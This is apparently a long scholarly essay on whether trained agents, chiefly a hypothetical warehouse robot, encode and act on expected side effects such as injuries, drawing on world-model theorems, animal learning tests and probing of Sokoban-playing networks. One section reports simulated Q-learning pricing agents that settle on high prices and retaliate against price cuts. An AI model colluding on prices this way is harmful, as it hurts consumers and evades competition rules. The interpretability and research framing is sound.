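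When a goal's depth is limited, the lamps don't reveal small risks. Each trip uses two sub-goals, one for entering the aisle and one for the result, and the lamp uses another, so a goal of depth 50 has room for 24 trips. At a risk of 1%, the chance that all 24 pass without an injury is 0.99²⁴, or 79%, so the robot flashes green at k = 0 and at every higher k, as it would if the aisle were safe. At this depth, the same is true of any risk below about 2.8%. At 1%, an injury becomes more likely than not only after 69 trips, which requires a goal of depth 139. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or imperfect success may not need to learn about some rare results.

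### An experiment and a limit

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each record length, and gave them goals of increasing depth.

More training and deeper goals both made the recovered probabilities more accurate. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. For these best-trained agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600, so increasing the depth beyond 100 barely reduced it. The error for the agents with the least training never fell below 0.155, probably because they had learned too little about the environment.

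All the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely on some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the guaranteed bound infinite. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is encouraging for using the method on imperfect systems. But the agents were model-based. Each learned a model of the environment from its training data and planned with it, and the observer's procedure recovered that model from outside. The experiment therefore does not show that model-free training would produce a world model.

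The theorem is uninformative for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem in the paper shows that no better proof could change this. The second theorem concerns *myopic* agents, which are optimal for every goal that they must achieve with their next step. Such an agent needs to know which action gives it the best chance of success, but not how high that chance is. For example, if every action in an environment has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probability of a given result, so an observer can learn nothing about that probability from the agent's choices.

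The warehouse robot with two stored values faces a choice of this kind, because it only has to rank the two routes correctly.

### Goals that never mention injuries

The observer could get information about injuries only by giving the robot goals about injuries, including "hurt somebody on more than two trips out of ten". The theorem covers only robots that are good at such goals. But injuries are a side effect of deliveries, and no company is likely to train a delivery robot to cause a minimum number of them. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals".

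*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves the narrower result that agents good only at tasks involving certain actions must encode a partial world model, accurate for those actions. A delivery robot might therefore have to encode how its movements affect parcels without having to encode how they affect people. A general-purpose robot that reliably obeyed instructions such as "deliver these ten parcels without hurting anybody" would come much closer to meeting the original theorem's conditions, because its goals would include avoiding injuries.

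A policy that pursues a single goal reveals very little about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment learns from seeing the best policy for one reward function. A warehouse with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, and each is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore provides 1,000 × log₂ 4, or 2,000 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. By comparison, the warehouse's transition function has 4 million entries. By the same count, the choice between the short aisle and the detour provides one bit, which is which route yields more reward.

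This calculation covers only what the policy's choices reveal, and it assumes a policy without memory or randomness. A network that makes the same choices could contain much more information, but an observer could not detect it by watching the network perform its one task.

Experience of widely varying conditions can also force an agent to learn about causes, even if its objective stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains informally that to control its reward under many kinds of disturbance, an agent has to know what affects the reward, what affects those things, and so on.

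An injury that carries no penalty and delays nobody does not affect the robot's reward, so the argument does not cover it. With a penalty of 5, injuries would affect the reward. A robot that then kept choosing well as the aisles filled and emptied, and as workers changed their habits, would have to have learned what leads to injuries. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as a robot's do.

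Adapting to new conditions requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose a shelf in a warehouse topples and a worker falls in the same time step. The transition function may be the same whether the shelf knocked the worker down or the worker pulled the shelf over. A robot could pursue any goal in the warehouse without knowing which caused the other, but it would need to know this to predict what would change if somebody bolted the shelf to the wall.

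### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained policies choose partly at random, and real robots never see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. Random choices weaken the guarantee, and the proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red lamps would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

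The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it applies even to a robot that cannot detect people at all. The goals in the proof concern what happens, whether or not the robot observes it. The robot needs knowledge only to choose which lamp to flash. After that, it can wander at random until it has entered the aisle often enough. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it.

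If the goals instead concerned only what the agent observes, the result might not hold. Cifuentes gives the extreme case of an environment where every state looks the same, so an agent can be optimal without encoding anything about the transition function. Similarly, a robot without a sensor for people could perform perfectly on every goal about what its camera and wheels register and still encode nothing about the people it hits.

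Cifuentes also proves that simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternatives, such as an injury on a single trip or a long run of trips without one. Goyal and Yadav prove a related result about hidden states in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. Their result applies to environments that an observer can restart, and so use to test the agent repeatedly.

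Nayebi relaxes another assumption by requiring the agent to do well only on average across the goals, as the agents in the 20-state experiment did. This is more realistic, but a robot that does well on average could have nearly all of the 4 million transition probabilities right and still be badly wrong about the one that leads to an injury, which is the error a court would care about.

To deal with hidden states, Nayebi has the agent bet on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation. A simple yes-or-no bet reveals only which side of 50% the agent's probability is on. A robot that bets on an injury might encode a 60% risk, which suggests recklessness, or a 99% risk, which suggests oblique intent. The observer can tell these apart by letting the robot choose between betting on the injury and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the injury bet even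 to a lottery with a 97% chance, it treats the injury as nearly certain. A lottery with a 0.5% chance could separate a 1% danger from none, which the lamps could not do at depth 50.

Such fine distinctions require a very good bettor. Nayebi's bound on the average squared error is 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the average shortfall and K is the number of evenly spaced lotteries. With 50 lotteries and perfect bets, the typical error is at most 0.01. If the robot's average shortfall is 4%, the typical error could be as large as 0.28.

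### From encoded to foreseen

Even if a robot met every condition of the original theorem, including competence at goals about injuries, this would not establish that it foresaw a particular injury. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan or for anything else. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

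They have good reason to be cautious. The observer calculates the probability from the robot's responses to many separate goals, and the proof doesn't require the robot to contain the number 0.2 or anything that represents it. The theorem applies to any agent design, including a giant table that lists the right action for every goal and every history, much like Block's table of conversations. Such a table might not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, because it need not contain any state that the robot relies on as an estimate of risk.

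The theorem guarantees that information about injuries will affect the robot's choices when somebody gives it a goal that mentions them. On an ordinary trip, however, its goal is to deliver a parcel, and the legal question is what it expected during that delivery. On Stark's account of belief, a readiness to respond correctly when asked would count for something, but on Stich's, the information would also have to be available to the robot's other decisions.

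A policy that fails to meet the conditions may still encode a world model. For example, a robot may learn an accurate world model but fail at many goals because it plans badly. Richens and colleagues accept that their procedure could miss this knowledge and that a probe might find it.

Another problem for a subjective legal test is that the original theorem recovers the true probabilities, because a competent agent's choices have to match them. A court applying such a test needs to know what the actor itself expected, rightly or wrongly. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant in which the agent does well according to its own world model instead of in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. If a robot wrongly treated workers as quick enough to jump clear, the observer would get a low estimate of the risk even in a dangerous aisle.

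This variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it, which is what is in dispute for a model-free policy. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make a similar assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, where they calculate how well an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour and use them to predict what the agent will do in new surroundings. Their results could help once other evidence had established that a robot had a world model.

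Older theorems show even less about what an agent has learned. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Such *representation theorems* let an observer assign beliefs to an agent without establishing that it has learned anything about the world. As Richens and colleagues point out, an observer might be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts completely at random. Savage's theorem also requires the agent to rank all its possible actions, while a policy shows only which one it selects. A robot's choice of the short aisle is equally consistent with a belief in a 20% risk and no concern for workers, or a belief in no risk and great concern for them. Only a robot with the first combination could be reckless in law.

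The slogan of the *good regulator theorem*, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. This list of responses counts as the model, even if the response is the same in every state. A robot that always took the short aisle, whatever was in front of it, could therefore count as a model of the warehouse.

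Tests based on bets can fail in the same way. If injuries are rare, a robot can bet against injury every time and almost always be right without distinguishing one situation from another. Nayebi therefore requires the tests to include enough cases in which each answer is clearly correct.

### Observed results and the results of acting

A program can make excellent predictions from records and still be wrong about what its own actions would cause. Suppose, as before, that workers are in the short aisle half the time, and that the robot injures somebody on 40% of the trips it makes while they are there. Human drivers used to look down the aisle first and enter only if it was empty, but the records leave out what they saw. The records show no injuries in the short aisle, so a program trained on them would predict none, which would be correct for the drivers. A robot that relied on this prediction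 and entered whether or not workers were there would injure somebody on 20% of its trips.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) states the difference formally. P(Y | H, A) is the probability of outcome Y given the history H and that somebody was observed taking action A. P(Y | H, do(A = a)) is the probability of Y if the controller itself sets the action to a. The two can differ if something hidden influenced both the recorded choice and its outcome, as the sight of the workers did here. Records also lack outcomes for actions that nobody took. Yu constructs a set of two-action environments and shows that a program that learns only from records, even unlimited ones, must fall short of the best policy in at least one of them. A single informative trial can remove this shortfall.

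Yu mainly studies a kind of robot that learns from demonstrations by predicting what will happen next, perhaps as a video, and then inferring the action that goes with it. Under ideal conditions, it chooses the same actions as a robot that simply copies the demonstrators. It predicts the future but doesn't compare the consequences of different actions. Legal foresight requires the robot to have connected a worker's fall with its own choice of route, and a predicted video of the fall would not establish that it had.

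Nayebi proves that even complete knowledge of what each action would cause does not generally settle *counterfactuals*, such as whether the worker who was hurt on Tuesday would have been safe if the robot had taken the detour. A court might need that answer to decide whether the robot caused the injury, but would not need it to decide whether the robot foresaw an injury.

A model-free robot that learns by trial and error has an advantage over one that learns from records. It chooses its own actions and enters the aisle both when workers are there and when they aren't, so its experience includes the injuries it causes. However, its reward may not train it to retain information about those injuries.

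## Behavioural tests of whether an agent acts on expected outcomes

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with rats, which also learn by trial and error and cannot report what they expect. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often, whether it expects the food or has just formed a habit. To tell which, experimenters change something that should matter only to a rat that expects a particular result, then watch what the rat does before it can learn from new experience.

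### Learning without reward

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. Rats that found food at the end every day made fewer and fewer wrong turns. Rats that never found food improved only slightly. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. Their errors dropped sharply the next day, to about the level of the rats that had been finding food all along. They had evidently learned the maze during the days without food, which Tolman called *latent learning*.

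The warehouse robot's learning rule could not produce this result. Without rewards, all its estimates would stay at 0. Once food appeared, one-step Q-learning would extend the changes in its estimates back by only one junction per run, so the estimates at the first junction would not change until the fourteenth run.

In latent learning experiments, rats retained information about a maze that had brought them no reward. This offers some support for the idea that a policy might foresee side effects, but rats evolved a tendency to explore, which they use in any maze. A network trained only on reward has no such tendency unless it helps with the task. Engineers can also train the network to predict its next camera image, but then it is no longer trained only on reward.

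### Making an outcome worse

The standard test for whether an animal acts on an expected outcome is *outcome devaluation*. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported a version in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food without having to do anything. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the lever's food and others an aversion to the second food. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer produced food, and those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

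Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Withholding the food was just as important, because a rat that pressed the lever and got disgusting food could have learned from that to stop pressing. The rats must therefore have connected the lever with that particular food.

Suppose the warehouse robot has learned its values with a penalty of 5 for each injury, so it stores 9 for the short aisle and 8 for the detour. The designers now raise the penalty to 20. A trip with an injury returns −10, which makes the short aisle worth

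0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

As with an increase to 15, a robot with a model switches to the detour at once, while the robot with a value table keeps using the aisle until it injures somebody. One update at α = 0.1 then brings its stored value down:

9 + 0.1 × (−10 − 9) = 7.1

The new stored value is less than 8, so the robot switches to the detour. A few harmless trips beforehand would raise the starting value, but never quite to 10, and an injury takes any value below 10 to below 8. One injury would therefore still be enough to make the robot switch. On average, the injury happens on the fifth trip. The robot fails a devaluation test because the test counts only the choices made before the injury.

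Rats can also fail a devaluation test. Akam and colleagues explain that a rat's learned actions are at first sensitive to devaluation but can become insensitive after long training, when psychologists call them habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as actions that an animal performs without having the goal in mind. The animal may still have the information, just as a driver on a familiar route may know that the bridge is closed today and still turn towards it. A failed test is therefore compatible with what Duff calls latent knowledge, which a person has but is not using.

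### Belief and desire in animals

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used tests like these to decide when an animal's action should be explained by its mental states. They proposed in 1990 that the action must result from a belief that it causes some outcome, combined rationally with a desire for that outcome. Experimenters change the desire by devaluing the outcome, and they test for the belief by changing what the action causes.

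One way to test whether an animal acts on expected outcomes is to give it the same reward whether or not it performs the action. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals then perform the action less. But a value table could produce the same result through ordinary learning, because the animal experiences the free rewards before the test.

A harsher test cancels the reward whenever the animal acts. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, which made the pigeon resume pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Two critics of the proposal, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, suggested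 that an animal that still gets food sometimes might reasonably go on believing that approaching brings food. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pecking returned because food had arrived on trials *without* pecking. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, those trials should have weakened the belief.

Behavioural tests can miss a belief that an agent holds. Rats that have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry do not change how hard they work for it when experimenters make them thirsty instead, unless they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats were acting out of habit, when becoming thirsty had not yet changed how much they wanted the solution. The same mistake is easy to make with a trained network. If the network never receives the reward function as an input, editing that function after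 training gives it nothing to respond to.

*Hierarchical Action Control* notes that many researchers now define goal-directed action by its sensitivity to both the value of an outcome and the causal link between the action and that outcome. This definition suits an outcome the driver wants, such as delivering the parcel, much better than a side effect, such as injuring the worker, because a driver who doesn't care about injuries can foresee them without changing her route.

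### A table that predicts outcomes

A learner can pass a devaluation test without having a full model. Peter Dayan proposed a method in 1993, the *successor representation*, which stores how often each state is likely to follow:

M(s, s′) = expected number of future visits to s′, starting from s, with later visits counting for less

The learner updates M from experience, much as Q-learning updates its values. It calculates the value of a state by multiplying each entry by the reward for the state it refers to, and adding up the results:

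V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

For the short aisle, the robot would store 1 for a quick delivery and 0.2 for an injury. With a penalty of 5, the value is 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9. When the designers raise the penalty to 20 and update R, the value immediately becomes 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. The robot would store the 0.2 even if injuries carried no penalty, because it counts visits regardless of their reward. Storing these counts represents a side effect much better than storing only the value 9, but the designers must first give injuries their own entry.

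The stored counts depend on how the world used to work. If the workers move from the short aisle to the detour, a robot with a transition model can combine this information with the rest of its model, but the successor table still links injuries with the short aisle.

| What the robot has learned | Penalty rises from 5 to 20 | Workers then move to the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Value table | Keeps to the aisle until it injures someone | Keeps to the detour until it injures someone |
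| Successor table | Switches to the detour at once | Keeps to the detour until injuries there correct the table |
| Transition model | Switches to the detour at once | Returns to the aisle at once, if it registers the move |

The successor table also combines how likely a result is and how soon it will happen into a single number. At a discount of 0.99 per step, an entry of 0.2 could mean a 20% chance of an injury now or a certain injury 160 steps later. The 20% chance would raise a question of recklessness, while the certain injury would raise a question of oblique intent.

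### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment usually gives each animal one critical test. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats a similar test over 201 trials. On each trial, a volunteer chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters. One option led to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other had the reverse odds. The volunteer then chose between two more options on that screen, each with a slowly drifting probability of paying money.

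The informative trials are those where an option leads to its unusual screen. Suppose a volunteer picks the "pink" option, ends up on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick the same option again, because it paid. A volunteer who uses the structure of the task reasons that blue is now the better screen and that the other option usually leads there. If both screens had seemed worth 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.6, the two options are now worth:

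"pink" option: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

"blue" option: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The 17 volunteers used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture model to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. People differed a lot, and only 10 of the 17 showed the dependence on transitions when analysed individually.

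### Habits that look like plans

The two-step task can't reliably identify planning, because a sophisticated habit can produce the same choices. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that treats the outcome of one trial, a win or a loss on either of the two screens, as a cue for the next. Using an ordinary model-free update, the agent learns eight values, one for each of the two options after each of the four cues. It learns rules such as "after a win on blue, choose the option that usually leads to blue", so it switches options after a rare transition leads to a win, as a planner would. But it doesn't predict which screen will follow when it chooses.

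A second simulated agent keeps a running estimate of which screen currently gives more reward and makes a fixed choice for each case. Its choices look even more like a planner's because it takes many past trials into account. Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner by testing which model best fitted the whole sequence of choices, but simpler analyses did not separate the two.

A warehouse robot could easily learn this sort of habit. If the aisle stays crowded for an hour at a time, so that late deliveries tend to come in runs, then "after a late delivery, take the detour" is a good rule, and a robot following it would seem to foresee the crowd.

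Researchers have since made the test harder to pass by habit. The version in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reverses which option usually leads to which screen. After a reversal, a fixed rule for choosing an option based on the last screen stops working, while a planner only has to learn the new transitions.

The same problem arises in studies of planning in orangutans, bonobos and ravens, which seemed to show these animals preparing for future events. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated two of these studies with a model that learns only the values of behaviours and situations, and reproduced the main patterns in their results.

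### Networks that learn the task's structure

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent neural network on a version of the two-step task over many episodes. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs and could carry information from one step to the next in its internal activity. They then froze its weights, so it could no longer learn by changing them, and tested it. It still adapted to wins and losses, and its choices showed the pattern associated with model-based control. The model-free algorithm had trained the network to learn in a second way, through its internal activity, an effect called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

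This is good evidence against inferring what a network can do from how engineers trained it, but weaker evidence that the network predicts the results of its actions. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained similar networks and compared their choice probabilities, trial by trial, with those of several candidate strategies. The networks matched a version of Akam and colleagues' second agent, not the planner. This agent infers which screen is currently giving rewards and responds out of habit. The networks moved closer to it as training continued.

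Such a strategy is more than a stored average, since the network has learned that the task has two hidden conditions and tracks which one it is in. A robot that learned in this way might represent "the aisle is crowded today" without representing what happens when it drives into the crowd. It could also complicate a devaluation test, because even with frozen weights it could change its route after a single injury by keeping a record of the injury in its network's activity. Testers would therefore have to look at the choices it made before the injury.

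In 2025, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar reported in *Nature* that recurrent networks with only one to four units could often predict the choices of individual people and animals better than standard cognitive models, in tasks including the two-step task. Because such small networks can describe behaviour in these tasks so well, the tasks are poor tests of whether an agent can foresee events in a warehouse.

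### Pricing agents that punish each other

Two agents that choose actions from tables of learned values can appear to threaten each other. Emilio Calvano and three other economists published simulations in 2020 in which Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices in the same market. In the basic version, each of two agents could choose from 15 prices and saw only the prices from the previous round, so each agent's table had 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices, but they generally settled on prices well above the competitive level.

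The economists then forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in response, and both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels over the next several rounds. The first agent usually lost more from the other's response than it had gained from its own cut. If people behaved this way, economists would say they were colluding, each keeping its price high because it expected the other to retaliate against a cut.

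Calvano and colleagues regard the pattern as a real strategy of reward and punishment, partly because prices were lower when the agents gave less weight to future profits. Others doubt this. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that such high prices can arise because the agents have not explored enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell much closer to the competitive level when agents also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

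Even if the punishment is real, the tables contain no prediction of it. Suppose each agent earns 10 per round at the high price. A cut would earn 13 in the first round, 5 in the next because the rival retaliates, and 10 per round after that. With a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 200 and cutting it is worth 198.25, so the agent keeps its price high. It would have learned the same two values in a market where the rival never reacted but customers stayed away for a round after every cut. If the rival were replaced by one that never retaliates, the agent would go on avoiding cuts until it happened to try one.

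An economist who has watched a rival retaliate many times may attribute their own expectation of retaliation to the agent. Some recent software systematically attributes expectations to agents in this way. *Intentional policy graphs* (2026) presents a method for explaining a trained agent's behaviour in terms of desires, intentions and expected results. In one example, the explanation is that an agent wants to interact with an object because this has a 0.99 probability of bringing its goal slightly closer. A policy graph summarises an agent's recorded behaviour, so this probability describes what usually happens when the agent acts this way. Such an explanation could help an investigator understand a robot, but a court would need separate evidence that the robot had the same expectation.

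### Testing for an unrewarded side effect

The human driver who operates the robot from another room would be easy to test. At first, her pay does not depend on injuries, and she takes the short aisle. The company then tells her that each injury will now cost her 20. If she takes the detour on her next trip, she must already have known that the short aisle was dangerous, because the message did not mention either route.

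In a similar experiment, thirsty rats learned several responses that each earned a drink, and the drinks differed only in a minor flavour. The experimenters then made one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with a drug that causes illness. In a test without drinks, the rats made fewer of the responses that used to produce that flavour. They had learned which responses produced which flavour, even though the difference had hardly mattered to them during training.

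The robot with a deep network has never lost reward for an injury as such. Engineers could teach it at the loading bay, away from both routes, that knocking over a padded dummy reduces its reward by 20. They would then freeze its weights, return it to the choice between the aisle and the detour, and record what it does before it hits anyone. If it expects a 20% risk of injury in the aisle and treats an injured worker like a fallen dummy, it should take the detour.

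Taking the detour would not by itself show that the robot expected an injury, because it might have learned at the bay to avoid anything shaped like a person. The steel barrier that could expose a misleading probe could also test for this. If the robot still took the detour when the workers stood behind the barrier, it would probably be avoiding people rather than expecting an injury. The experiment would also need a second robot, trained at the bay to avoid knocking over empty crates, to check that a new penalty doesn't simply make robots more cautious. This robot would be a control, like the rats that acquired an aversion to the free food.

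The engineers might also vary the penalty to estimate the probability the robot assigns to an injury. The short aisle earns 2 more than the detour, so a robot that assigns an injury probability p should switch to the detour when the penalty exceeds 2/p. This threshold is 10 for a 20% risk and 200 for a 1% risk. A robot that switched at a penalty of 2.1 would be acting as though an injury were almost certain. The estimate assumes that the network weighs the new penalty against its other rewards as the formula does, and a network trained on a few fallen dummies may not.

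This design avoids retraining the robot in the aisle itself, which could create the expectation the engineers were looking for. Training at the bay provides no information about what happens in the aisle, so a robot that passed with all the controls must already have had that information. A robot that stored it as a successor table would also pass. Passing may still be enough for a court, since recklessness requires that the defendant was aware of a risk, however he calculated it.

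A robot that failed might never have connected the dummy with a real worker, like the thirsty rats that had not learned that the sugar solution could relieve their thirst. Or part of its network might predict injuries without influencing the route. Giving the robot more time to compute before it moves, which improves the play of some Sokoban agents, would not show which explanation was correct, because the robot could use that time to work out a faster delivery. Researchers would have to look inside the network to distinguish a robot that expected the injury and ignored it from one that never expected it.

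## Experiments inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

If a robot's network predicts an injury, the prediction must be in its internal activity while it chooses an action. Researchers have studied this kind of activity in networks that play Sokoban and chess, and found that both networks represent moves they have not yet made and use these representations to choose the next move. It is less clear whether either network represents the harm a move will do.

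### Reading and changing a network's activity

Each unit in a network produces a number, its *activation*, which changes with the input. To build a probe, researchers record the activations in many situations, label each situation with the fact of interest, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. The formula usually has one set of weights for each possible label. For each label, it multiplies the activations by that label's weights and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total.

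Suppose two activations in the warehouse robot are 2 and 1, and the probe has to predict whether the robot will turn left. With weights of 1 and −1, "left" gets a total of 1. With weights of 0 and 2, "not left" gets a total of 2. The second total is higher, so the probe predicts that the robot will not turn left.

A successful probe can still mislead, because it may compute the answer itself from raw information that the network passes along. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by training a second probe on the network's input for comparison. The network may also contain the information without using it, and only an intervention can rule this out. In the example, researchers could add the weights for "left" to the two activations, making them 3 and 0. The totals would then be 3 for "left" and 0 for "not left". If this makes the robot turn left much more often than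 a random change of the same size does, the activations that the probe reads probably help to steer the robot. In a cruder intervention, called *ablation*, researchers remove some of the activity and measure how much worse the network performs.

### A model-free network that plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes. *PACE* (2026), a paper on the timing of agents' decisions, points out that a box in a corner is therefore stuck for good, and that one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

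In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that plays Sokoban very well. The usual version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board, arranged in a matching grid, and the network carries them over from one move to the next. The training is model-free. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a version trained with a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. The agent lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

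*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a network plans. Most earlier definitions of planning required an explicit world model, which would rule out a model-free agent. The paper's definition instead requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

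To look for plans, the researchers trained probes for two concepts. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never", so a probe that read one square's 32 activations had only 160 weights.

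Each probe's score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed pushes and false alarms. The box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction when applied to the network's second layer. A probe given only the same square of the board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That comparison is rather unfair, because a single square contains so little information about the game. When both probes were given a patch of nine squares, the board probe scored about 0.4 for upward and downward pushes, and the network probe scored about 0.93.

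Together, the predictions across the board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The network's plans became better predictions of what the agent would later do. Since nothing on the board had changed, the network must have improved them by further computation.

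The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, consists of examples. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way. Over the next few ticks, it replaced that route with a longer one. In other levels, the network planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept to the old route.

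For the third condition, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers edited its activations to represent "never" along the short route and to represent the first move of the long route, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

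| Layer edited | Agent's route | Same, random edit | Box's route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random edits varied a lot from one random probe to another, but edits based on trained probes did better in every layer. This is good evidence that the routes are plans the network acts on, at least in simple levels designed to have two clear options. Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on 24,000 data points from difficult standard levels, where editing the box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time.

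### How the network builds a route

The probes showed that the DRC has plans, but not how it makes them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. They examined each of the network's 96 *channels* separately. A channel is one of a layer's 32 activations, viewed across the whole board. They classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold the routes. For example, if a channel for "box goes right" is highly active on some square, a box that reaches it will go right.

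The researchers tested this by erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels in the same way. There were more path channels than other channels, which could have explained part of the gap, so they also erased just 37 path channels, chosen at random. The solve rate then fell by 41.3%.

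The network extends a route using *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how each square's activity affects its neighbours at the next tick. One kernel spreads activity in the "box goes right" channel from a square to the square on its right, where a box pushed right would land. Other kernels turn the route at corners or extend it backwards from the targets. The network builds the route from both ends until the two parts meet. Its learned weights contain part of a transition function, although nobody gave it one.

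The network can also abandon a route. Obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and the same kernels spread them backward along the route, erasing it square by square until another can replace it. The researchers describe this as a form of backtracking. If two routes for a box remain, the more active one suppresses the other.

This mechanism supports Bush and colleagues' second condition, though in a limited sense. The network predicts where a push will leave a box and drops routes that don't get through, but it does not seem to compare how good the results would be. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of route length in the path channels, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Their 2024 study had also looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. The network usually chooses the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers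 used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An observer who saw only the agent's usual choices might have concluded that it compared the routes' total penalties.

The detailed analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the same mechanisms in four others trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design, and preliminary signs in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is unusually convenient for planning because the agent sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance.

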